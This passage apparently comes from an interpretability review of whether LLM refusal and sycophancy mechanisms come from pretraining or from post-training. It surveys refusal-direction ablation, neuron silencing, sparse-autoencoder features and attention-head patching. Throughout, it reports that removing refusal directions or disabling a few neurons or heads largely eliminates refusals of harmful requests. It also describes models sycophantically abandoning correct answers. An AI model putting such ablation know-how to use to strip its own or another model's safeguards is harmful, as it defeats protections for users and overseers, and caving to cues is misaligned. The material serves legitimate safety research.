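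Zhou and colleagues' comparison of middle layers is harder to explain this way. When they translated the middle-layer states of aligned models into words, they got negative words for harmful prompts and positive ones for normal prompts. In the base model Llama-2-7b, they got neutral words such as "answer" for both.

JailbreakBench is better for probing because each harmful prompt has a harmless partner with a similar structure, which makes phrasing a much less useful cue. A probe could still use alarming words to tell the prompts apart. For example, it could use a base model's representation of "bomb" as a word about weapons, even if the model had no general notion of a harmful request. A detection head that relied on that kind of representation would count as repurposed rather than inherited.

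Weng and colleagues also fit a new probe for every checkpoint, and two probes can be equally accurate while relying on different signals. A stricter test is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the aligned one. Du, Li and colleagues did this for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). On six sets of true and false statements, the base model's probe and the aligned model's own probe differed by less than four percentage points in how accurately they classified the aligned model's states.

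Du and colleagues didn't try this with harm, but they tested whether the base model's refusal direction works in the aligned model, and it mostly doesn't. Removing the aligned model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the aligned model's direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Du and colleagues picked the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so part of the difference may come from comparing different places in the network.

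These results are compatible with inherited recognition, because a base model can consistently represent harmful and harmless prompts differently even if that difference doesn't control refusal in its aligned version. But the results make it less safe to assume that equal probe scores reflect the same signal. A harm probe that transferred from base to aligned models as well as the truthfulness probe did would be much stronger evidence of inherited recognition.

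### Neurons and features with a new function

Studies of smaller units also suggest that post-training gives existing parts a new use. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts in eight pairs of base and aligned Llama and Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Silencing these neurons in the aligned models cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 78–93% to 2–58%.

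In the base models, changing the activity of the corresponding neurons altered the topic or wording of the text but didn't produce refusals. Silencing the neurons is a weak test, because most of the base models refused few requests to begin with. Amplifying them is a better test, and Herring and colleagues report that this never made a base model refuse.

They conclude that fine-tuning changes the function of these neurons rather than their structure, but this holds only at the level of layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers contained 82% of the 200 most discriminating neurons before alignment and 87% after it. But neurons selected for knowledge of capital cities or for grammar were concentrated in the same layers, so the location is not specific to harm.

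Most of the 200 neurons that respond most strongly to harm in the aligned models were not among the top 200 in the base models. The two sets shared only 17 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B, though this is far more than chance would give (about one in the Llama model, even counting only the last three layers). Some neurons do keep their sensitivity to harm through alignment. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) describes neurons tied to refusal that already separate harmful from harmless prompts in four Qwen3 base models.

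Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, examined features instead of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal states by adding up a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. They trained the autoencoders only on base models, yet the same dictionaries described the aligned models' states almost as well. In the aligned models, the features became active under different conditions, a change they call drift.

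Their refusal experiment used one model, Gemma-2-2B, and a dictionary of 65,536 features from one of its middle layers. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the aligned model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only 5 features were in both sets. They then combined the features in each set to match the aligned model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

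Removing the copy built from the aligned model's list lowered the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the copy built from the base model's list lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the aligned-model copy to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, and adding the base-model copy almost never did. So features that were available in the base model, but were not its strongest responses to harm, contribute to refusal after alignment, and they look repurposed in the sense used for heads.

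The better copy has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. A dictionary learned from a base model can't show whether the rest involves features that fine-tuning created. Galichin and colleagues also used a chat template for the aligned model and a plain line break for the base model, so the template may have caused some of the drift.

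The small overlap between the two lists of features does not necessarily contradict the idea that recognition of harm is inherited from the base model. The features were compared at the last position of a chat prompt, where an aligned model has probably begun to prepare its answer, so those that respond to harmful prompts may be involved in refusing rather than in recognising harm. Comparing features at the harmful word itself, or at the end of the request, would test recognition better.

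### From attention layers to single heads

The 18-pair comparison can't show whether any one head's role came from pretraining or post-training. A layer's AUC could stay the same even if a different head took over picking out "bomb". Post-training could also strengthen one head and weaken another. Running the same probes on each head's output before and after post-training would distinguish these cases.

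Attention as a whole also changed. Its specificity for refusal words doubled, and Zong and colleagues found that aligned attention weights restored more refusals when the MLPs were aligned too. Most likely, pretraining supplies most of what early attention needs to pick out harmful content, and post-training makes most of its changes in the MLPs and smaller ones in attention. Many detection heads would then be inherited from pretraining or strengthened by post-training. This account is less informative about refusal heads, because their role depends on a connection that was weak or absent before post-training.

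That connection was weaker in some base models than in others. Given the same plain prompt, base Qwen2.5-7B had slightly more net MLP refusal writing than aligned Gemma-2-9B (4.9 against 4.7). Some base models may therefore have begun to learn refusal before official alignment training.

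## Do base models refuse on their own, and is their pretraining free of alignment data?

Base models do refuse some harmful requests, though how many depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported refusals by base Llama-2-7b and the first Gemma 7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In September 2024, a group of interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three other base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both findings contradict a common assumption that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

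If a base model already refuses, some of the heads that its chat version uses to refuse may date from pretraining. But if the pretraining text included alignment data, such as chatbot conversations, those heads could have acquired their role in refusal from that data.

### How often base models refuse

Three later papers give refusal rates for other base models. Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives rates for Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gives them for a Qwen, a LLaMA and a Ministral model.

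| Base model | Harmful requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B | 100 from JailbreakBench | 48% on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 21% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20, each in several versions | 26–36% |
| Qwen | 200 from GuidedBench | 97.5% |
| LLaMA | 200 from GuidedBench | 47.5% |
| Ministral | 200 from GuidedBench | 29.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, partly because refusals are hard to count in a base model. The 2024 team looked for stock phrases at the start of the output, as did Du and colleagues, whose list includes "I don't" and "I am not". Under that list, an answer that began "I don't know much chemistry, but" would count as a refusal. Burnat and Davidson found phrase matching uninformative for base Olmo-3-7B, whose outputs averaged 433 tokens against 31 for the instruct version. They had another language model judge the answers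 instead.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference between model families. Their base Qwen3-8B answered 33% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 72% for Gemma-2-9B. Some of the prompts were scrambled or encoded, so a model could fail to answer because it didn't understand them. But base Qwen3-8B also refused 17% of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 6% for the Llama model and 0.4% for the Gemma model.

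Prompts affect refusal about as much as the choice of model does. To get sensible answers from a base model, researchers usually format the request as a conversation between a user and an assistant. This format can itself suggest a refusal, because a polite assistant might well decline to help with a bomb. Burnat and Davidson found that base Olmo-3-7B refused 26% of requests described as standalone and 36% of the same requests described as coming from a live user. Luo and colleagues' safety scores for base Llama-2-7b also varied widely with the system prompt.

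The first few tokens of an answer can change whether a base model refuses. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave base Olmo-3-7B different openings and let it continue. After "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. After "Okay" and a comma, it refused less and gave more harmful answers. When a full stop and two line breaks came before "Okay", it refused more selectively, much as its post-trained versions do. The weights were the same each time, so this base model can refuse fairly selectively when its answer starts the right way.

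### Moving the refusal direction between models

A base model and its chat version could refuse through different internal mechanisms. The 2024 team tested this with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They computed one direction from the base model and another from the chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and applied each to the base model. Adding a direction should cause refusals if the base model can act on it, and removing a direction should stop refusals if the base model depends on it.

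Adding either direction made the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing the refusal direction almost eliminated their refusals. The team concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a mechanism that these base models already used.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Adding a direction still caused refusals, but removing it didn't stop them. In many of its refusals, the model wrote that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations instead. Removing Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but removing the base model's direction did not.

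Du and colleagues ran the transfer in the opposite direction, from base to chat, for the same Qwen and Gemma models. The table shows how often the chat models refused.

| Chat model and requests | Untouched | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful, direction removed | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma, harmful, direction removed | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen, harmless, direction added | 3% | 68% | 27% |
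| Gemma, harmless, direction added | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues describe the transfer as unsuccessful in both models. That description fits Gemma, but removing the base model's direction from Qwen eliminated most of its refusals. They took both of Gemma's directions from the same layer and token position, so a difference in location can't explain why the transfer failed in Gemma.

It may seem odd that Gemma's direction carries over from chat to base but not from base to chat. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model refuses because of a signal of strength $s$ along a unit vector $u$, and we remove a different unit vector $v$. The signal left along $u$ is

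$$u^{\top}\left(s\,u - v v^{\top} s\,u\right) = s\,(1 - c^2)$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$. If $c$ is 0.7, about half the signal remains, whichever model supplied which vector. Now suppose that both models refuse when the signal is at least 3, and that its normal strength is 4 in the base model and 10 in the chat model. Removing the other model's direction leaves about 2 in the base model, which stops refusing, and about 5 in the chat model, which doesn't.

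So Gemma's results could mean that fine-tuning greatly strengthened a mechanism that the base and chat models partly share, or that the chat model kept the base model's mechanism and learned another one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base and chat directions have very low cosine similarity, so removing one should hardly affect a signal along the other.

### The OLMo checkpoints

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stage by stage, computing refusal directions for five checkpoints using 60 harmful AdvBench prompts. The base checkpoint rarely refused, and removing its direction changed almost nothing. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly every prompt, and removing its direction reduced refusals. The reduction was considerably larger in the later checkpoints, although their directions were very similar to the SFT one.

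The OLMo base model rarely refuses, so removing the direction could hardly have reduced its refusals. This result is therefore only weak evidence that OLMo differs from Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction would be more informative, but Labunets tests only removal in this comparison. In base Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Du and colleagues found that removing the model's own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, while adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Labunets acknowledges that the OLMo base model may have other refusal mechanisms that this method misses.

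Labunets also offers a reason why a single effective direction might appear only with refusal training. Training data often contains refusals that open with the same word, such as "I" in "I'm sorry". Let $h$ be the last-layer state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, $w_v$ the output vector for token $v$, and $p_v$ that token's current probability. If the target token is $r$, training pushes the state in the direction

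$$-\nabla_h \ell = w_r - \sum_v p_v\, w_v$$

The term $w_r$ is the same for every refusal that starts with the same token, so many different harmful prompts get a similar push. The push on earlier layers is more complicated, but Labunets found that it was also concentrated in a few directions.

To test this, Labunets fine-tuned the instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. Training stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. Removing a single direction reduced refusals less when the first words were more varied.

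If base models have learned more varied ways of declining, removing a single direction may not stop them from refusing. This could explain the results for LLaMA 1 and base Llama-3.1-8B. A base model without an effective refusal direction may therefore still contain heads that contribute to refusal.

Du and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Tülu 3 instruction data, and OLMo 2's SFT data is a variant of that collection. Removing the Llama model's own refusal direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%. So in two different base models, closely related SFT data produced near-total refusal that depended only partly on one direction. The fine-tuning data seems to considerably influence how a model implements refusal.

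Neither model size nor open training data fully explains why base OLMo 2 refused so little. Qwen 1.5 0.5B is smaller and does refuse, and Olmo-3-7B, whose data is also open, refused about a third of its requests. The remaining possible explanations are the models' training text and how researchers prompted and scored them, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

### What is in the pretraining text?

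Soon after the 2024 results appeared, other researchers objected that Qwen and Gemma weren't clean examples of base models. Qwen's developers said they had used earlier Qwen models to filter Qwen2's pretraining text and write some of it. They had also mixed in instruction data, as they said they had done with previous Qwen models. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe utterances. The 2024 team added this concern to its list of limitations.

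Each practice could affect refusal differently. Synthetic text can directly pass on an aligned model's refusals. Instruction data teaches the conversational format, even if none of the examples contains a refusal. Filtering can make existing refusals relatively more common. Suppose the raw text contains 1,000 harmful requests, 900 answered and 100 refused. If a filter deletes 800 of the answered ones, the share of refusals rises from 10% to 50%, and a model trained to predict the next token will learn that higher share.

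*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* also suggests safety filtering and safety examples in pretraining as possible reasons for its base models' refusals. Safety text can have this effect when researchers add it on purpose. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections cut one base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to below 3%. We don't know whether such text explains the 97.5% for Qwen, because nobody outside the company can search the training text.

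For some other models, anyone can. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists OLMo, Pythia and Amber among the families whose developers have released their training data. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted chatbot phrases in four collections of text: the Pile (Pythia's training data), Dolma v1.7 (an approximation of OLMo 2's pretraining data), and the OLMo 2 data for SFT and preference training. These are occurrences per billion tokens:

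| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |

The first phrase never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. In Dolma, it occurs at a rate of about 700 times per 2.6 trillion tokens. Dolma is therefore contaminated, but only very slightly, and Šekrst found that the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model rarely used such language about itself. The model had learned to portray a chatbot but did not act as one by default, since 74% of the passages in which it wrote as an AI in the first person came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

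Šekrst studied how models describe themselves, not whether they refuse, and a chatbot can refuse without using any of these phrases. Still, the last row of the table may show where claims of incapacity come from. People wrote "I don't have access" long before chatbots existed, and a base model could adapt such sentences to refuse a request.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia are partial controls for contamination, and both suggest that a base model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts. LLaMA 1's web text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 test. Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up check with a plain user-and-assistant format. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though in many cases it claimed to be unable to help. Pythia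 also wrote a lot of nonsense, so it is hard to know how many of these refusals were responses to harm.

The controls don't rule out that contamination changed the kind of refusal. The two models with refusals most like a chatbot's, Qwen and Gemma, also shared an effective direction with their chat versions, and LLaMA 1 had neither property. Chatbot text in the pretraining data could explain both differences, but so could filtering or LLaMA 1 being an older and weaker model.

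Retraining a model on edited text would separate these explanations, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues have done this for reasoning. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, a selected mixture used late in pretraining, includes worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of these solutions begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mixture and retrained the model from the same checkpoint. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it scored 37% on a mathematics test, compared with 2% without the edit.

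The original cue, "Okay", also kept working. The edited model almost never wrote it on its own, but still solved problems when Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied it. The cue had already improved accuracy before mid-training, which probably explains why removing it from the later data didn't erase its effect. An equivalent experiment on refusal might therefore have to remove chatbot text from all of pretraining, because a mechanism learned from that text at an earlier stage could otherwise survive and seem to come from ordinary text.

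Safety data used before alignment training can also affect a model in ways that its refusal rate doesn't show at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of Pythia-1B were pretrained on 500 million more tokens, one on web text and the other on safety text. After identical SFT, they refused about equally often. But when both then went through DPO on general preference data, the copy trained on safety text lost less of its refusal on all three benchmarks.

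### From directions to heads

These studies measure refusal rates and whole-model directions in base models, not individual heads. The refusal direction could be identical in a base model and its chat version, and transfer perfectly between them, even if a different head supplied most of the refusal signal in each. Fine-tuning could also change the direction through the MLPs while leaving a detection head unchanged.

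When adding the chat model's refusal direction makes a base model refuse, the base model's later layers must at least preserve that signal until it reaches the output. They may also amplify it, using refusal heads or MLPs that existed before fine-tuning. But the residual stream carries an added vector forward even if no later component responds to it, and the vector may raise the scores of refusing words by itself. Researchers could test whether later components contribute by adding the direction while holding the base model's later heads at the outputs they produce without it, then doing the same with its later MLPs.

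Adding a direction also bypasses whatever normally detects harm, so it provides no evidence about detection heads. The better evidence for detection heads is still the recognition of harm in base models' attention layers, but the pretraining text of most of the models in that comparison isn't public. Researchers could compute Chu and colleagues' detection score for every head in Pythia, whose training text contains almost no chatbot language. If some heads picked out harmful words, ordinary text would have been enough to form them. Running the same test on OLMo's intermediate pretraining checkpoints could show whether such heads appear before or after the developer adds synthetic data.

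## Has post-training been seen to create heads, or only to tune existing ones?

Language models often drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, which is a form of sycophancy. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the individual heads behind this behaviour already exist in base models, and that post-training changes when and how strongly they act.

The best evidence that post-training creates heads comes from models trained to reason about mathematics, but in that work a head can count as new just because its score passed a cutoff.

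### Heads that follow a wrong suggestion

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, which is text that suggests a wrong option without real evidence for it. The cue might be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that gives the same question a wrong label. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the suggested option with it.

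To find the heads responsible, they took prompts on which an aligned model gave in to the cue and answered wrongly. They patched in each head's last-token output from the same question without the cue, and ranked heads by how often this restored the correct answer. Patching the top eight heads together on a mostly separate set of prompts restored the correct answer in 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread across more heads, and patching eight restored the correct answer in only 44% of cases.

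The different cues act largely through the same heads. When Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three types of cue in Llama and Gemma, those heads restored 60–98% of the answers lost to the fourth type. But no single head was essential. In four of five models, replacing the best head's output with its average reduced caving hardly more than doing the same to a random head.

They divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and writers, which attend mainly elsewhere but restore many answers when patched. This resembles the split between detection heads and refusal heads. However, several readers had almost no effect when patched alone, so attention to the suggested letter is weak evidence that a head affects the answer. The same caution applies to detection scores for harmful words.

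### Base weights in the aligned model's heads

If alignment had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their old weights should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the aligned model. In the SFT checkpoint of Tülu-3-8B, whose base model is Llama-3.1-8B, the caving rate was 0.80 before the copy and 0.81–0.82 after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99. Copying the heads' key and value weights in the Tülu model also changed little.

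In this weight swap, as in others, the heads still receive the aligned model's residual stream as input, so the result shows only that the difference between the base and aligned models isn't in these heads' own weights.

A control experiment in the other direction may be more informative. Gupta and colleagues put the first twelve layers of the Tülu SFT checkpoint into base Llama-3.1-8B, mainly to check that copied weights can change behaviour. Caving in chat format rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and the share of questions answered correctly without a cue rose from 3% to 72%. The readers and writers they identified in Llama are all in layer 15 or later, so these heads kept their base weights. Gupta and colleagues didn't check whether the same heads carry the cue in the hybrid, but any head after the copied layers that carries it has its pretrained weights. Copying only the MLPs of the first two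 layers still raised caving to 0.57.

### Why testing only in chat format misleads

Whether alignment seems to increase caving depends on the prompt format. Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models in plain text and in each aligned model's chat template. The table shows how often each model caved on questions that both models in the pair answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base → aligned | Chat format, base → aligned |
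|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% |

In chat format, alignment seems to create nearly all the caving in Llama and both Gemma models. But in plain text, their base models cave at least as often as the aligned ones. Only OLMo-2 caves more after alignment in both formats, and its plain-text increase is no longer significant when caving is measured from the answers the models write rather than the probabilities of the option letters.

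The chat comparison is misleading because base models haven't learned to use the chat template. In chat format, the first four base models in the table answered only 11–16% of the questions correctly. The Llama comparison therefore uses only 40 questions, compared with 173 in plain text. Many of the base model's correct answers may also be accidental, in which case it had no real answer for a cue to change.

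A comparison of refusal heads could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a base model has a head that picks out "bomb" in plain text, but an unfamiliar chat template disrupts it. If both models were tested only in chat format, the head would seem to come from alignment. Testing only in plain text could instead hide a change that alignment did make, because an aligned model may not refuse normally without its template. Testing both models in both formats is therefore safer.

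### Two hundred ordinary conversations

Gupta and colleagues next measured how little training it takes for a base model to follow a cue in chat format. They fine-tuned base Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The share of cued prompts on which the model picked the suggested option rose from about 0.2 to between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on which examples they used. For the Tülu SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples, the share was 0.80.

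Patching the eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained separately from the same base, reversed 54–73% of the answer changes in the briefly tuned models. Patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Training on 200 code examples raised caving almost as much, and patching the same eight heads reversed 37–58% of the changes.

Fifty steps of training on unrelated conversations are unlikely to build a cue-following mechanism from scratch, let alone one that uses the same heads as Meta's model. The briefly tuned models did know fewer answers than the Tülu checkpoint (48–54% correct without a cue, compared with 73%), which may have inflated how often they caved. A fairer measure is susceptibility, or how much a cue raises the probability of the suggested option. It was 0.47 for both on a separate set of prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers.

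The fine-tuning also changed the weights of the attention heads, so we can't conclude from it that the original heads were sufficient. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by changing no weights. They placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, and the base model's caving rose from 0.22 to 0.69. Patching three reader heads and three writer heads reversed 53% of the answer changes that these turns had made possible, compared with at most 7% for random heads. These heads count as inherited under the definition used here because they do the same job in the base model.

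The chat format also mattered. The base model caved on 19 of 41 questions when the eight chat turns came first, but on none when the same text was written as plain question-and-answer pairs. Llama's pretraining text isn't public, but it may include chatbot conversations, from which the model could have learned some of this sensitivity to chat roles.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Gupta and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 to examine a single stage of post-training, RL with automatically checked answers. They compared each model's DPO checkpoint with the final model, which had also gone through this RL stage. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was the 70B Tülu model, whose weights barely changed during RL.

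To find the source of the increase, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and left everything else unchanged. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{DPO, with RL attention}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}$$

For example, if susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO and 0.46 after RL, and the swap raises the DPO model to 0.44, then $M$ is about 0.67. The measured values of $M$ were 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions of the swap in Tülu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B.

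The first control experiment in Tülu did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Some random sets of six layers moved as much of the difference as the chosen layers did, and these sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding all the layers already implicated, and none moved as much as 30% of the difference in either direction. Since they chose the new controls after seeing the first results, the evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen layers is good but not conclusive. They also list thirteen tests in the paper that missed criteria set beforehand.

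The swap doesn't show that RL changed the heads in those six layers, because an attention pattern depends on the layer's input as well as its weights, and an earlier MLP could have changed that input. Changing the readers' attention directly had no useful effect on Tülu's susceptibility and accounted for only part of the difference in OLMo. So RL seems to have strengthened a broader route through the middle layers. That route already worked in the base model. When Gupta and colleagues scaled those layers' attention to the cue in base Llama-3.1-8B from zero to four times its normal strength, susceptibility rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.23.

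### The same heads, with more than twice the effect

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched heads one at a time in a base model (Llama-3.1-8B), which Gupta and colleagues didn't do. They also separated heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that produce an answer of any kind.

Chen and colleagues used three versions of each question: a plain one, one with a wrong opinion added, and one with no opinion but the letters of two options swapped. Adding the opinion and swapping the letters both change the letter that the model gives. The researchers patched each head's output from the plain run into the other two runs. In the instruct model, some heads in layers 0 to 16 mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, so they call these opinion heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both cases and seem to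 retrieve the answer.

As in Nguyen and colleagues' patching, a head's effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that patching it closes. Patching just four opinion heads cut the instruct model's rate of agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%. (The rate began at 100% because they kept only questions on which the opinion had worked.)

They then scored the same heads in base Llama-3.1-8B:

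| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each model | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and instruct effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base → instruct | 0.051 → 0.116 | nearly equal (0.117 and 0.118) |

Random lists would share, on average, about 0.2 heads in either group, because there are 544 early heads and 480 late ones. Both types of head clearly existed before post-training, which left the late heads almost unchanged and seems to have strengthened the early ones.

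The early heads' effect may not have doubled, however. Chen and colleagues picked the ten strongest heads in the instruct model and looked up the same heads in the base model. Heads picked for high scores in one model will tend to score lower in another, even if training did nothing. The slope of 1.33, which uses all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase, although noise in the base scores would make that slope too low. Part of the increase could also come from the chat template, which was used only for the instruct model, though the prompts for both models gave the opinion as a bare statement ("The answer is (B)").

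These heads are also active outside multiple choice. In the instruct model, eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest for open trivia questions. The heads Gupta and colleagues found had much less effect outside multiple choice, where patching them restored 16% of answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of those heads may mainly help select an answer letter, which a base model must do for any multiple-choice question.

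### New heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang's *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions with long reasoning and mapped the model's circuit for competition problems every 100 steps. To trace each circuit, they kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections between components, then removed those below a threshold. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

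The starting model's circuit had 56 heads. SFT on the worked solutions added 34 others, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most of those 34 stayed until the end. RL added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems, and many heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

When Park and colleagues silenced about ten of the heads that SFT had introduced, scores on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 13.3, 38.5 and 56.0 to almost zero. This is the strongest evidence in this literature that training can give a head an essential function it didn't have before.

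But a head can enter a circuit after a very small change. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a head's only important connection scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 after it. The head counts as emergent even though its score rose by less than a quarter. Park and colleagues also measure the change in each head's importance $I$:

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}$$

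Ignoring normalisation, the head in the example should get $E = 0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, a small increase. But the paper calculates importance after removing the weak connections, which sets $I_{\text{before}}$ to zero and gives $E = 1$, the largest possible increase. So this measure also can't distinguish a newly formed head from one that was just below the threshold.

The two circuits also come from different prompts. Each prompt included the opening of a typical answer from the model being studied, such as "To determine" for the starting model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. A head might appear in only one circuit because the two texts need different processing.

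In their own results for Qwen3-8B, turning off the model's reasoning mode brought many more heads into the circuit, although the weights were the same. Heads can therefore appear in a circuit without further training.

The collapse after ablation is harder to dismiss, but the results table compares the ablated scores with the starting model's scores, not with the trained model's scores before ablation. The table also names the starting model in every row, which leaves some doubt about which model was ablated. If the starting model was ablated, the supposedly new heads were already essential before training.

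Silencing a few heads can also ruin a model's benchmark scores for causes unrelated to reasoning. Park and colleagues silenced heads from a circuit for trivia questions in a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained on another model's reasoning. Its scores on all four benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, fell to zero. Silencing the model's emergent reasoning heads lowered scores much less, with one falling from 66.2 to 59.0 and another from 30.0 to 26.6. In the 7B version, silencing the reasoning heads raised three of the four scores.

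Another experiment suggests that the emergent heads were already active before post-training. Park and colleagues changed the strength of these heads in the starting model. Amplifying the SFT heads by 30% cut the model's score on the hardest benchmark from 13.3 to zero, and halving the strength of a group of RL heads raised its score on another from 56 to 63. Changes this size shouldn't matter much if the model barely uses the heads. Before post-training, the heads may have been doing the same job as they do after it, but more weakly, or they may have been doing a different one.

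The starting model was the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math, so a head that formed during this training would be new only compared with an already post-trained model. Park and colleagues conclude that RL mostly reorganises existing pathways, and they claim new ones only for SFT and distillation. Their evidence for SFT fits strengthened or repurposed heads about as well as it fits new ones. Researchers could tell these apart by running the true base model and the trained model on identical text and comparing every head's score without a cutoff.

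### Heads that suppress refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it will refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning, a drop the paper calls the refusal cliff. Better aligned reasoning models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

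Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each head's output at the cliff to find the heads responsible. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. After these refusal suppression heads, about 3% of all heads, were disabled, the models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests.

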